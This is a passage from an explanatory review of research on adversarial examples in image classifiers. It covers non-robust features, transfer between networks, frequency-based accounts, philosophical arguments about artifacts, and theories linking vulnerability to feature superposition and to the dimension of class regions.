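(weighted average of t_n · ⟨x_n, z⟩) + ε · F(z) / ‖Σ_k λ_k y_k x_k‖.

The first term comes from the pictures and their wrong labels, and ⟨x_n, z⟩ measures how similar z is to the picture x_n. The second comes from the perturbations and has the same sign as F(z), the first network's decision. With random targets, the contributions to the first term largely cancel. The contributions to the second add up, because every image labelled +1 contains the same faint blend and every image labelled −1 contains its negative. If z is weakly similar to all N training images, the second term grows faster than the first by a factor of about √N, so with enough images the new network makes the same decision as the first.

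The proof covers only perturbations much smaller than those researchers use in practice, because the maximum length it allows shrinks as the training set grows. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), by the same researchers, extends the result to any data distribution, provided that the two-layer network is wide. Neither the formula nor the first proof implies that the information in the perturbations is incomprehensible to people, and Kumano and colleagues do not address whether it is robust or non-robust.

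### Why perturbations transfer between networks

Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer between real networks much as Tsipras and colleagues do in the weak-cue example, by proposing that separately trained networks come to use many of the same non-robust features. To test this, they took the fixed-target images they had made using a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, and trained five designs on them: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and a fresh ResNet-50. Each design's accuracy on untouched photographs indicates how well it picks up the original network's non-robust features. They also measured how often the original network's adversarial examples fooled ordinary, correctly trained models of each design. The accuracies were between 25% and 50%, and the transfer rates were between 60% and 100%. Designs that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool, including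 with targeted attacks. This is a correlation across five designs, and those most like the ResNet-50 may resemble it in other ways.

Engstrom and colleagues later added a sixth set of perturbations, which Preetum Nakkiran, one of their commentators, had built not to transfer. As the trend predicts, networks could not learn to classify well from them. Nakkiran's perturbations are thus examples of adversarial bugs. Ilyas and colleagues argue that even if every such bug were removed, networks would still be vulnerable as long as they used features that are predictive and brittle.

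Shared features should also lead two models to the same wrong answer. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, checked this on three collections of small images and found that most of the fooled models repeated the first model's mistake. But even when two networks had the same design and starting weights, about 20% of one-step targeted attacks on one of the collections, STL-10, led the second network to a different wrong label. Waseda and colleagues suggest that the perturbation on a cat picture can contain features of both dogs and frogs, and that one network gives more weight to the dog features and the other to the frog features.

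Networks that learn different features may not share adversarial examples at all. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a linear and a quadratic classifier trained on handwritten digits with an added artefact. Both were vulnerable to small perturbations, but to different ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks with different training objectives, such as naming the object in an image and filling in hidden parts of it.

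Transfer alone doesn't show that the shared features are non-robust. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that perturbations computed on a robust model can fool standard models more often than perturbations computed on another standard model. The paper attributes this to robust features being more universal, so different networks are more likely to share them.

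## Later machine experiments on whether the invisible cues are real

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, with a reply to each. Some commentators repeated the relabelled-image experiment with one change, to find out what the new networks had learned from.

### Perturbations that contain no cue

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for perturbations that fool a network without adding any cue to the target class. Ordinary attacks probably do add such cues. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that pushes a dog picture towards "plane" may make it slightly bluer, and blue really does predict planes. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different starting weights. The attack then searched within the budget for the image x′ that minimises

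L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x′, y),

where f is the network under attack, f_1 to f_10 are the others, t is the target class and y the correct one. The first term is small when f gives the wrong label, and the second is small when the other ten still give the right one. A bluer picture would raise the second term if the other networks also associate blue with planes.

The table compares these perturbations with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10. The last two columns come from a repeat of the fixed-target experiment, with the next class as the target.

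| Perturbations | Success on attacked network | Success on a new network | Retrained network gives true class | Retrained network gives next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ε = 8 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ε = 8 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fooled the network they were made to attack but hardly ever fooled a new one. A network trained on the perturbed images learned only to match their visible content to the shifted labels, so it chose the true class less often than random guessing would.

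Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such bugs exist but cited their finding that retrained networks follow the perturbations more than the visible content. The rows for ordinary attacks suggest that this does not always happen. At ε = 8, the retrained network followed the visible content more often. Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite, but with a larger network, a different budget and ten times as many attack steps.

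Nakkiran also built a task meant to have no fragile cues. The images are entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was also robust after one pass through 10,000 such images. But once it had trained long enough to fit 99.9% of them, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its classification of almost every test image. Training can therefore make a network vulnerable even when the data contain no invisible cues.

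Whether that task lacks non-robust features depends on how they are defined. Nakkiran considers the definition by Ilyas and colleagues vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that matches it on the natural data and differs only on other inputs. Under that definition, every dataset contains useful non-robust features, so their existence in photographs reveals nothing specific to photographs.

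Nakkiran points out that the original experiment also has a practical consequence. Someone could perturb each training picture towards the next class but keep its correct label. Because the classes play symmetrical roles, a network trained on these pictures should give 43.7% of ordinary photographs the previous class's label, calling cats birds, for example. Anyone who inspected the training data would see ordinary pictures with correct labels.

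### Leaked cues and copied mistakes

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a network can learn from the robust cues that leak into the relabelled CIFAR-10 images. He took the ten weighted sums of pixels that a robust linear model computes, one for each class, and verified analytically that they are robust. Then he trained a classifier on the relabelled images that could use only these ten numbers. With random targets, it classified 23.5% of untouched photographs correctly, where guessing would get 10%. A more flexible robust model might pick up more, so the leak may be larger. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, but that is the score Ilyas and colleagues reported for Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 their random-target network scored 63.3%.)

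With fixed targets, Goh's classifier scored 6.8%, below chance, because the robust cues pointed to the wrong label. Leaked cues therefore don't seem to explain any of the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained with fixed targets.

In his other comment, Goh is surprised that the fixed-target experiment distinguishes sums of many fragile cues from his mixtures of a visible cue and brittle noise, since no one has a concise definition that separates the two.

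Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, after which it was right about 63% of the time, and used it to label the training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled, unaltered and with their wrong labels. A new network trained on them classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly. Wallace also used a network trained to classify handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an "8". A second network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

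Wallace concludes that the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its answers. Engstrom and colleagues cite Nakkiran's images as evidence that the answers alone are not enough. The labels on those images also match the first network's answers, but a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify photographs. The training images must also contain cues that hold for new photographs.

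But those cues could be visible to people. For example, Engstrom and colleagues suggest that a half-trained network may label a horse on a green background "frog" because it associates green with frogs, and that the new network then learns the same association. Labels that look absurd to people can thus teach a network a cue that anyone can see. The main reason to think the cues in the relabelled images are hard to see is that the perturbations are small.

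### Useful under one way of training

All of these networks learned by predicting labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature, like those people use, should help under many training methods. They tested three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar outputs for different alterations of an image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of an image, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise.

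As training data, Li and colleagues used images that they had rebuilt from the features of a robust or a standard model, following the procedure of Ilyas and colleagues. After training each network, they added a simple linear classifier on top, trained that on the same images with their labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs. They divided the resulting accuracy by what the same method achieves when it trains on the original images, and took the lowest ratio over all methods:

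usefulness across methods = min over methods T of [ accuracy from the rebuilt images under T / accuracy from the original images under T ].

On CIFAR-10, this was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Training with labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
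| Diffusion model | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Usefulness across methods, as reported | 0.672 | 0.134 |

(By definition the last row should contain the lowest ratio, so the figure for non-robust features should be no higher than 0.074.)

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They compare these features to backdoors, meaningless patterns that an attacker plants in training images so that a network associates them with a label. The comparison is imperfect because the non-robust features helped networks classify unaltered photographs, while a backdoor predicts the label only where someone has planted it.

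The test also favours visible features. When a truck picture is rebuilt from a standard model and labelled "frog", a method that doesn't use labels has to learn from whatever dominates the image, which is the truck. Nothing in its training singles out the faint pattern associated with frogs. Images rebuilt from a robust model look more like their labels. Failure under the other methods may therefore show only that the cues are faint, not that they aren't real. A thin wing bar may be the best way to tell two species of warbler apart, but someone who learned about birds by filling in missing parts of photographs could easily overlook it.

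Robust features don't pass a comparable test either. Li and colleagues attacked networks trained on images rebuilt from a robust model. Those trained with labels kept 18.9% accuracy under a perturbation length of 0.5, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had found. But at ε = 4, accuracy was only 0.23% with the worst of the four training methods. If a property has to survive every training method to be real, then the robustness of robust features isn't real either. It seems more reasonable to conclude that what a network takes from an image depends on both the image and the training.

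### What the cues consist of

One proposal is that the cues are fine detail. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes of brightness to ripples a few pixels wide, and a Fourier transform F gives the strength of each. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, divide the transformed image z = F(x) at a chosen radius r. Inside the radius are the low frequencies z_l, and outside it the high frequencies z_h. Transforming each part back gives two images,

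x_l = F⁻¹(z_l) and x_h = F⁻¹(z_h),

one blurred and the other containing only edges, grain and fine texture. Wang (2020) summarises the hypothesis in an article of the same name: within a limited collection of photographs, the high frequencies correlate with the meaningful content, and a network picks up both. People go by the meaningful content, so the network's behaviour puzzles them.

Wang and colleagues present this as one explanation among others and say that its main assumption holds in some cases. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that most tests of the idea don't divide the spectrum rigorously, and propose bands based on how the image's energy is spread over the frequencies. People can also see some fine detail, such as whiskers and small print, which consist largely of high frequencies.

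Springer and colleagues, in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suspect that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, like a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The alternative is that these features respond to quirks of the dataset unrelated to anything recognisable. To test this, they trained networks on relabelled images in which only non-robust features would help predict the label. They then tested the networks on images rebuilt from robust models, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance.

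On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, networks trained with random targets got 21% to 23% of these images right. That is about the size of the leak Goh measured, so this result alone proves little. Networks trained with fixed targets got 11% to 14%. That is only slightly above chance, but the visible content had taught these networks wrong labels, so they should have scored below chance without help from something else. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the fixed-target networks scored 22% to 24%. Springer and colleagues put chance there at 11%, but the baseline is higher if dogs are as over-represented in the test images as they are in Restricted ImageNet.

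The idea would explain why a perturbation can look like static when the cue it exploits is visible. A network's detector for nose texture responds to visible noses in ordinary photographs, but it may also respond to a faint pattern that looks nothing like a nose. Nakkiran's objection to the definition involves this sort of feature, which tracks a visible cue in natural images but not in perturbed ones. A network could also learn from such a feature in the fixed-target experiment. The experiment therefore shows that perturbations alter something predictive, but not that natural photographs contain predictive patterns that people can't see. The filtered photographs of Yin and colleagues are better evidence for such patterns.

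### Separating the bugs from the features

If some perturbations alter predictive features and others exploit blind spots, it would help to know how common each kind is. Crawford and colleagues, in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), measure this with four extra networks that have the same design and training as the attacked one but different starting weights. They average the four networks' output probabilities and compare the average for the original image x with the average for the perturbed image x′:

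score = JS(x, x′) / typical JS between natural images of the two classes.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A score of 1 means the other networks' outputs for the dog picture and its perturbed version differ as much as their outputs for a real dog and a real cat. A score near 0 means their outputs hardly change, so the perturbation probably exploits a bug in the attacked network.

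The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The middle column covers sharpness-aware training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights.

| Budget ε | Standard model | Sharpness-aware training | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
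| 16 | | | 24.5% |
| 32 | | | 3.5% |

Against a standard model, the smallest perturbations are mostly bugs, while nearly all perturbations at ε = 8 also change the other networks' answers. Crawford and colleagues infer that altering a predictive feature takes a larger perturbation than exploiting a bug. Robust models withstand larger perturbations of both kinds. Sharpness-aware training removes many of the bugs but doesn't make the features harder to change. The average perturbation needed to change a feature had a length of 0.38 with or without this training, compared with 1.61 for a robust model.

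Crawford and colleagues also repeated Nakkiran's experiment. Networks trained on perturbations designed not to transfer scored 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for ordinary perturbations. After a random mix of flips, crops, slight rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Images with non-transferring perturbations kept theirs only 4% of the time and went back to the correct label 86% of the time.

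The same method offers an answer to Li and colleagues, who took the weak robustness of networks trained on rebuilt images as a sign that the data are not the only source of vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues found that such a network had 2.0% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 61.6% for the robust model that supplied the features. Most of the successful attacks on it also changed the answers of the other networks, so they were not bugs. When Crawford and colleagues rebuilt the images again using the new network's features, the results looked like their starting pictures, as they do with a standard model. Apparently, the rebuilt images used to train the network still contained non-robust features, and it learned them through ordinary training. This fits the idea that robust features have non-robust parts. It also weakens the test by Springer and colleagues, which relied on only robust features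 being useful in the rebuilt images.

The score counts a perturbation as altering a feature of the data if other networks react to it. But all five networks have the same design and training images, so the score would count a quirk that the design produces every time as a property of cats.

### Cues that help and cues that mislead

In medical images, a cue that experts cannot see could affect a diagnosis. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton and colleagues ran the random-target experiment on five collections of medical images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, with ε = 4. They measured balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally. Networks trained only on perturbed, relabelled images reached 59.2% on slides of nine tissue types, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, where chance is 50%.

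Because Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, some of this accuracy may come from leaked robust cues. They also say that a radiologist would find the pictures unchanged but mislabelled, though they didn't ask any radiologists.

Mouton and colleagues then trained robust models to see what happens when networks rely less on non-robust features. On clean images, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% for the tissue slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% for the retinal scans. When they degraded the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar changes, the standard model's accuracy dropped to 24.9% on the tissue slides and 27.7% on the retinal scans, while the robust model kept 45.8% and 60.9%. The robust model did better on degraded images in every dataset except the chest X-rays. Ordinary image degradation therefore seems to destroy the cues that raise accuracy on clean images, at least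 in small pictures and with the one network design tested.

Non-robust cues may also mislead a network when nobody has altered the image. In *Natural Jammers* (2026), Zhang and colleagues sorted the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by whether a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one classified them correctly. Both models were right on 33,071 photographs and both were wrong on 9,787. Only the standard model was right on 5,002, which they call spurious, and only the robust model was right on 2,140, which they call jammed. The jammed share stayed between about 3% and 5% with other designs and other robust models.

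Removing the high frequencies raised the standard model's accuracy on the jammed photographs from 0% to 31.8%. A stronger filter cut its accuracy on the spurious ones from 100% to 23.7%. Part of this contrast follows from how the photographs were sorted. By definition, the standard model gets every jammed photograph wrong and every spurious one right, so filtering couldn't lower its accuracy on the first group or raise it on the second. Two standard models would also disagree on some photographs, so the size of the jammed group doesn't by itself show that non-robust cues cause the errors.

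Zhang and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which they combined the high frequencies of a jammed photograph with the low frequencies of a photograph that both models had classified correctly. If the fine detail were a cue to the wrong class in any photograph, the hybrid should often get the jammed photograph's wrong label. It did so in only 0.17% of cases. When they split a jammed photograph and recombined its own parts, it kept its wrong label 99.9% of the time. They conclude that fine detail misleads the model only when it lines up with the rest of a particular picture.

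Trimming 2% from the edges of the photographs and resizing them moved 738 of the 2,140 jammed photographs out of the group and 873 new ones in. Models of different designs also had few jammed photographs in common, typically less than 15% of either group. Errors that depend this much on the framing and the model seem less likely to come from a pattern that belongs to a class. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the interaction between model and data.

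### Signal, noise and artifacts

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that the debate has mostly recognised only two possibilities, noise and real signal, and proposes artifacts as a third. An artifact depends on the instrument but can still be informative. A lens flare, for example, predicts the position and brightness of light sources in a scene, so it isn't noise. But the flare wasn't in the scene itself, and its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the light source.

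Another of his examples is the Gibbs phenomenon from signal processing. A sum of finitely many smooth waves cannot reproduce a sudden jump exactly and always overshoots next to it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. This also affects the frequency experiments, because a filter with a sharp cutoff, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, adds ripples of this kind around edges. Their filtered photographs therefore differ from the originals in these ripples as well as in the missing detail.

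Buckner doesn't think a cue is an artifact just because people can't perceive it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see vivid contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us, and those contrasts may explain a mating display. He connects this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald so far has been green, but it has also been "grue", which means green before some future date and blue after it. The evidence fits both words equally well, so the puzzle is why we should expect the next emerald to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had tuned our sense of similarity to properties that helped our ancestors. Buckner points out that this gives us some reason to trust the similarities we see, but no reason to think that patterns we don't see will stop being predictive.

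What counts as an artifact also depends on the purpose. A film director may add lens flares that an astronomer would remove. Buckner suggests several ways to decide whether a predictive pattern is an artifact. Researchers can look for its cause, as they did with the checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images, which they traced to a setting in the network and learned to reduce. They can also check whether very different methods find the same pattern. Crawford and colleagues' four extra networks are too alike for this check. The training methods that Li and colleagues compared are more varied, and non-robust features did badly under most of them, although a faint but genuine cue might have done badly too.

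Buckner's last suggestion is to intervene. On sunny days, he used to get migraine auras when he cycled through a certain forest where light flickered through the trees. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but taking medication for it would not have changed the trees. A similar test is possible for a cue in tissue slides. If the cue disappears when the same slide is scanned on another machine, it came from the scanner. If it changes with the disease while the scanner stays the same, it is related to the tissue. Mouton and colleagues tested only artificial corruptions and name independently collected images as a useful next step.

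## Theories that locate the fault in the model

The explanation based on the relabelled-image experiments is that adversarial perturbations exploit brittle patterns in the training data that networks learn to use. Two newer explanations look for the cause in the network itself. One concerns how the network stores what it has learned, and the other concerns which images it assigns to a class. Neither requires photographs to contain cues that people can't see.

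### Three features in two dimensions

Researchers who study the inside of networks often assume that a layer represents each thing it detects as a direction. A layer of n units produces n numbers for an image, which are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. More fur in the image moves the point further in the "fur" direction. A feature in this sense is one of these directions, whether or not it helps to predict a class. At most n directions can all be at right angles to one another, so a layer that represents more than n features has to let some of them overlap, which is called superposition.

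A layer with two units can represent three features as directions in a plane, for example feathers to the right, wheels upwards and fur to the left. The next layer measures each feature by how far the two units' combined output lies in that feature's direction, and counts negative values as zero. If a picture contains only one of the features, all three measurements are correct. Feathers and fur cancel each other out, but they seldom appear in the same picture, so adding the third feature causes few errors.

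An attacker can make features of different classes appear together, for example by showing a picture of a bird on a bicycle to a network that labels it by the strongest signal.

| Feature | Amount in the picture | Reading | Amount after the attack | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Wheels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fur | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Adding fur to the image changes the label from "bird" to "bicycle", although the attacker added no wheels and removed no feathers. This happens because the model represents three features with only two units. With a third unit for fur, the added fur would not have changed the readings for wheels and feathers. The damage also depends on the angles between the three feature directions. If they were 120 degrees apart, every feature would interfere equally with the other two, and the strongest feature would always have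 the strongest reading.

Gorton and Lewis describe the same attack for layers with many features. If the attacker changes feature i by δ_i, and its direction overlaps with the target's by o_i, the target's reading changes by

Σ_i δ_i · o_i.

Many tiny changes can add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. If 1,000 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05, changing each by only 0.02 can raise the target's reading by 1, as much as if the target were fully active. A network can learn to ignore small readings, but it learns this from ordinary images, in which the interference from overlapping features mostly cancels.

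### Does less interference make a network robust?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this idea on very small networks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, though they hesitated to say how much of the problem it explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis extended the test. Their model squeezes 100 input features x into 20 units and then tries to restore them:

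h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where W and b are learned numbers and ReLU turns negative values into zero. When most inputs are zero most of the time, the model can afford to store more features. Gorton and Lewis used this to vary the amount of superposition across 30 models. The more features a model stored per unit, the more an attack increased its error. For attacks worked out from the model's weights, the correlation was about 0.99. There was one exception, a dip in vulnerability where the models had arranged their features in opposite pairs.

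Adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit. But the trained models were often more robust than expected from that number, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others.

Real networks are harder to test, because nobody knows their features or can adjust their superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis took ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. For each network, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a long list of candidate features, using only a few at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Strong attacks increased the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351, while single-step attacks hardly changed it.

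None of this shows that superposition makes real networks vulnerable. Adversarial training could change both robustness and superposition by removing features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) argues for this explanation using the same small model. Elimadi made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 faint, and treated the faint ones as non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels he tried, while ordinary training kept every feature at two of those levels. But the model only restores its inputs, so no feature predicts a class, and "non-robust" here just means faint. Judging by his settings, the attack was also about five to seven times as large as the highest value a faint feature could have, so it is not surprising that the model dropped them.

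Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted the features that a layer effectively uses as

F = exp( −Σ_i p_i log p_i ),

where p_i is feature i's share of the total activity. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one of them accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of units gives the amount of superposition.

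Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of features on two-class tasks but lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18s were trained to distinguish 1,000 classes, which may be why they showed only a reduction. Bereska and colleagues conclude that robustness can improve whether superposition rises or falls. Their counts depend on how well the autoencoders recover the features, and their study does not settle whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability.

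Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided autoencoders by looking at the last layer, where each class has a known direction. They first used an artificial task in which the correct class is the one with the most evidence in the input, so they could check by arithmetic that a perturbation had not changed the correct answer. When the network had as many units as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. With fewer units than classes, attacks succeeded, and their direction closely matched the one predicted from the overlaps. That match is weak evidence, since the network was linear and the attack followed its gradient. But the failure of every attack without superposition shows that interference can be enough to make a network vulnerable.

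Results from the same task could explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks trained from different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence was correlated across all the classes, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that made a model label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps between the class directions predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. But with two units, all ten class scores depend on the same two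 numbers, so changing one score is bound to change the others. The side effects show that attacks follow the geometry of the last layer, but not that this geometry made the attacks easy. According to a survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat across these transformers. Reducing interference between classes therefore doesn't seem to be enough to protect a network. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

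### What people could see of an interference attack

According to Gorton and Lewis, perturbations look like noise because an attack that works through interference alters many features that have nothing in common except that their directions overlap with the target's. In the example, a trace of fur produced the label "bicycle". Someone who recognised the fur would still have no reason to guess "bicycle". People should therefore be unable to decipher this kind of attack, even if every feature it changes is familiar. It also shouldn't sway them unless their visual system happens to have the same overlaps. Most attacks would probably be mixtures, however, because an attacker who wants "bicycle" also gains by adding a trace of wheel, which people might be able to use.

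Interference alone doesn't explain the relabelled-image experiment. A network trained on pictures of birds with a trace of fur, labelled "bicycle", would learn to associate fur with bicycles, which wouldn't help it recognise real bicycles. Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of parts that are useful in their own right. This would help explain the result, but it would also mean that the new network learns from those useful parts, as Ilyas and colleagues say.

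The feathers example shows another overlap between the two theories. The reading for feathers is really feathers minus fur. It predicts birds in ordinary photographs, but an attacker who can add enough fur can reverse it. It therefore fits the definition of a useful non-robust feature, even though people can see both feathers and fur. Superposition could be one way networks acquire the mixed features that Goh described. The theories differ on what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues say this depends on the data and the permitted perturbations, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature may be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

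### Everything a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues look at the network from the outside. For each class c they consider the set of all possible images that the network confidently assigns to it,

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

which they call the class's perceptual manifold. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so each image is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, and the set is a region of that space.

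To sample the region for "cat", they start with random noise and follow the gradient towards "cat", as in a targeted attack but without a perturbation budget, until the network is more than 90% confident. Another noise image gives another sample. They measure the dimension of the resulting collection in two ways. The participation ratio is

(Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²,

where λ_j is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in any other, the ratio is 2. A third direction with a tenth of the variance raises it only to about 2.2.

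The other method compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The more similar the two distances are, the higher the dimension. On a flat sheet, the second neighbour is typically 41% further away than the first, but in 20 dimensions it is only 3.5% further. The method underestimates high dimensions unless there are an enormous number of samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

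For a standard network that classifies 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, the participation ratio was about 3,060 for each class, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap was wider for larger images.

| Model and class | Dimensions of image space | Participation ratio, model | Participation ratio, photographs |
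|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 classes | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet classes | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP is a model that scores how well an image fits a written description. Salvatore and colleagues gave it a string of random letters and found that the set of images it scored as a match had about the same dimension as the sets for real descriptions.

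They argue that these sets are so large that every image is close to all of them, which is why a small perturbation can turn anything into a cat. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they call the mismatch with human perception exponential. To illustrate the point, they model a class as an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space with D. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

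(D − d)/6 + max{ 0, √(d/6) − R }²,

where R is the typical radius. Every dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds a sixth, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. But an attacker with ε = 8 can only cover a squared distance of about 3, so the model shows the direction of the effect and not its size. Dimension alone doesn't determine distance, either. A tiny ball has all 3,072 dimensions and is still far from almost everything.

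### Eighteen networks

The theory predicts that robust models should have lower-dimensional classes. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy at ε = 8 ranged from 0% to over 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell, to about 250 for the most robust models, and the squared distance from a noise image to the sample reached from it rose from near zero to about 600. Nobody had trained these networks to have low-dimensional classes. A smaller set of ImageNet models followed the same trends.

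These two trends are partly linked, because both depend on how far the sampling procedure has to move the noise. Pure noise varies equally in every direction, and a million noise images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. A slight change to the noise is enough for a standard network to label it "cat", so the samples keep nearly all the variety of their starting points. The figure of 3,060 therefore means that almost any noise image is close to one the network labels "cat". It is not an independent measurement of the region's shape, because less varied starting points could give a much lower number for the same network.

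The 90% confidence threshold may also account for part of the fall in dimension. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident about photographs they classify correctly, but robust ones are only 60% to 70% confident. The threshold therefore includes typical photographs for a standard network and excludes them for a robust one.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found an opposite trend. It searched random flat slices through image space for images that the network assigned to a given class. A line and a plane in a room usually meet, while two lines usually don't, so the smallest slice that reliably meets a class reveals the class's dimension. This study too found more than 3,000 dimensions for CIFAR-10 classes, but networks with higher-dimensional classes were generally more accurate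 and coped better with noise and other corruptions. Networks trained on random labels, which can't learn human categories, had lower-dimensional classes. These findings don't refute the later result, because they use a different measure and corruptions are not worst-case attacks, but they show that low-dimensional classes aren't necessarily human-like.

The samples themselves provide more direct evidence. Samples from standard networks look like static, as do those from a network with 43% robust accuracy, whose classes had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000. Salvatore and colleagues could recognise a horse, a dog and a deer in samples from a network with 71% robust accuracy, where those classes had ratios of 140, 133 and 80. They made these judgements themselves, from a few images, and tested no participants. Even in the most robust models, the main directions of variation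 in the samples matched those in photographs hardly better than chance.

### Noisy cats

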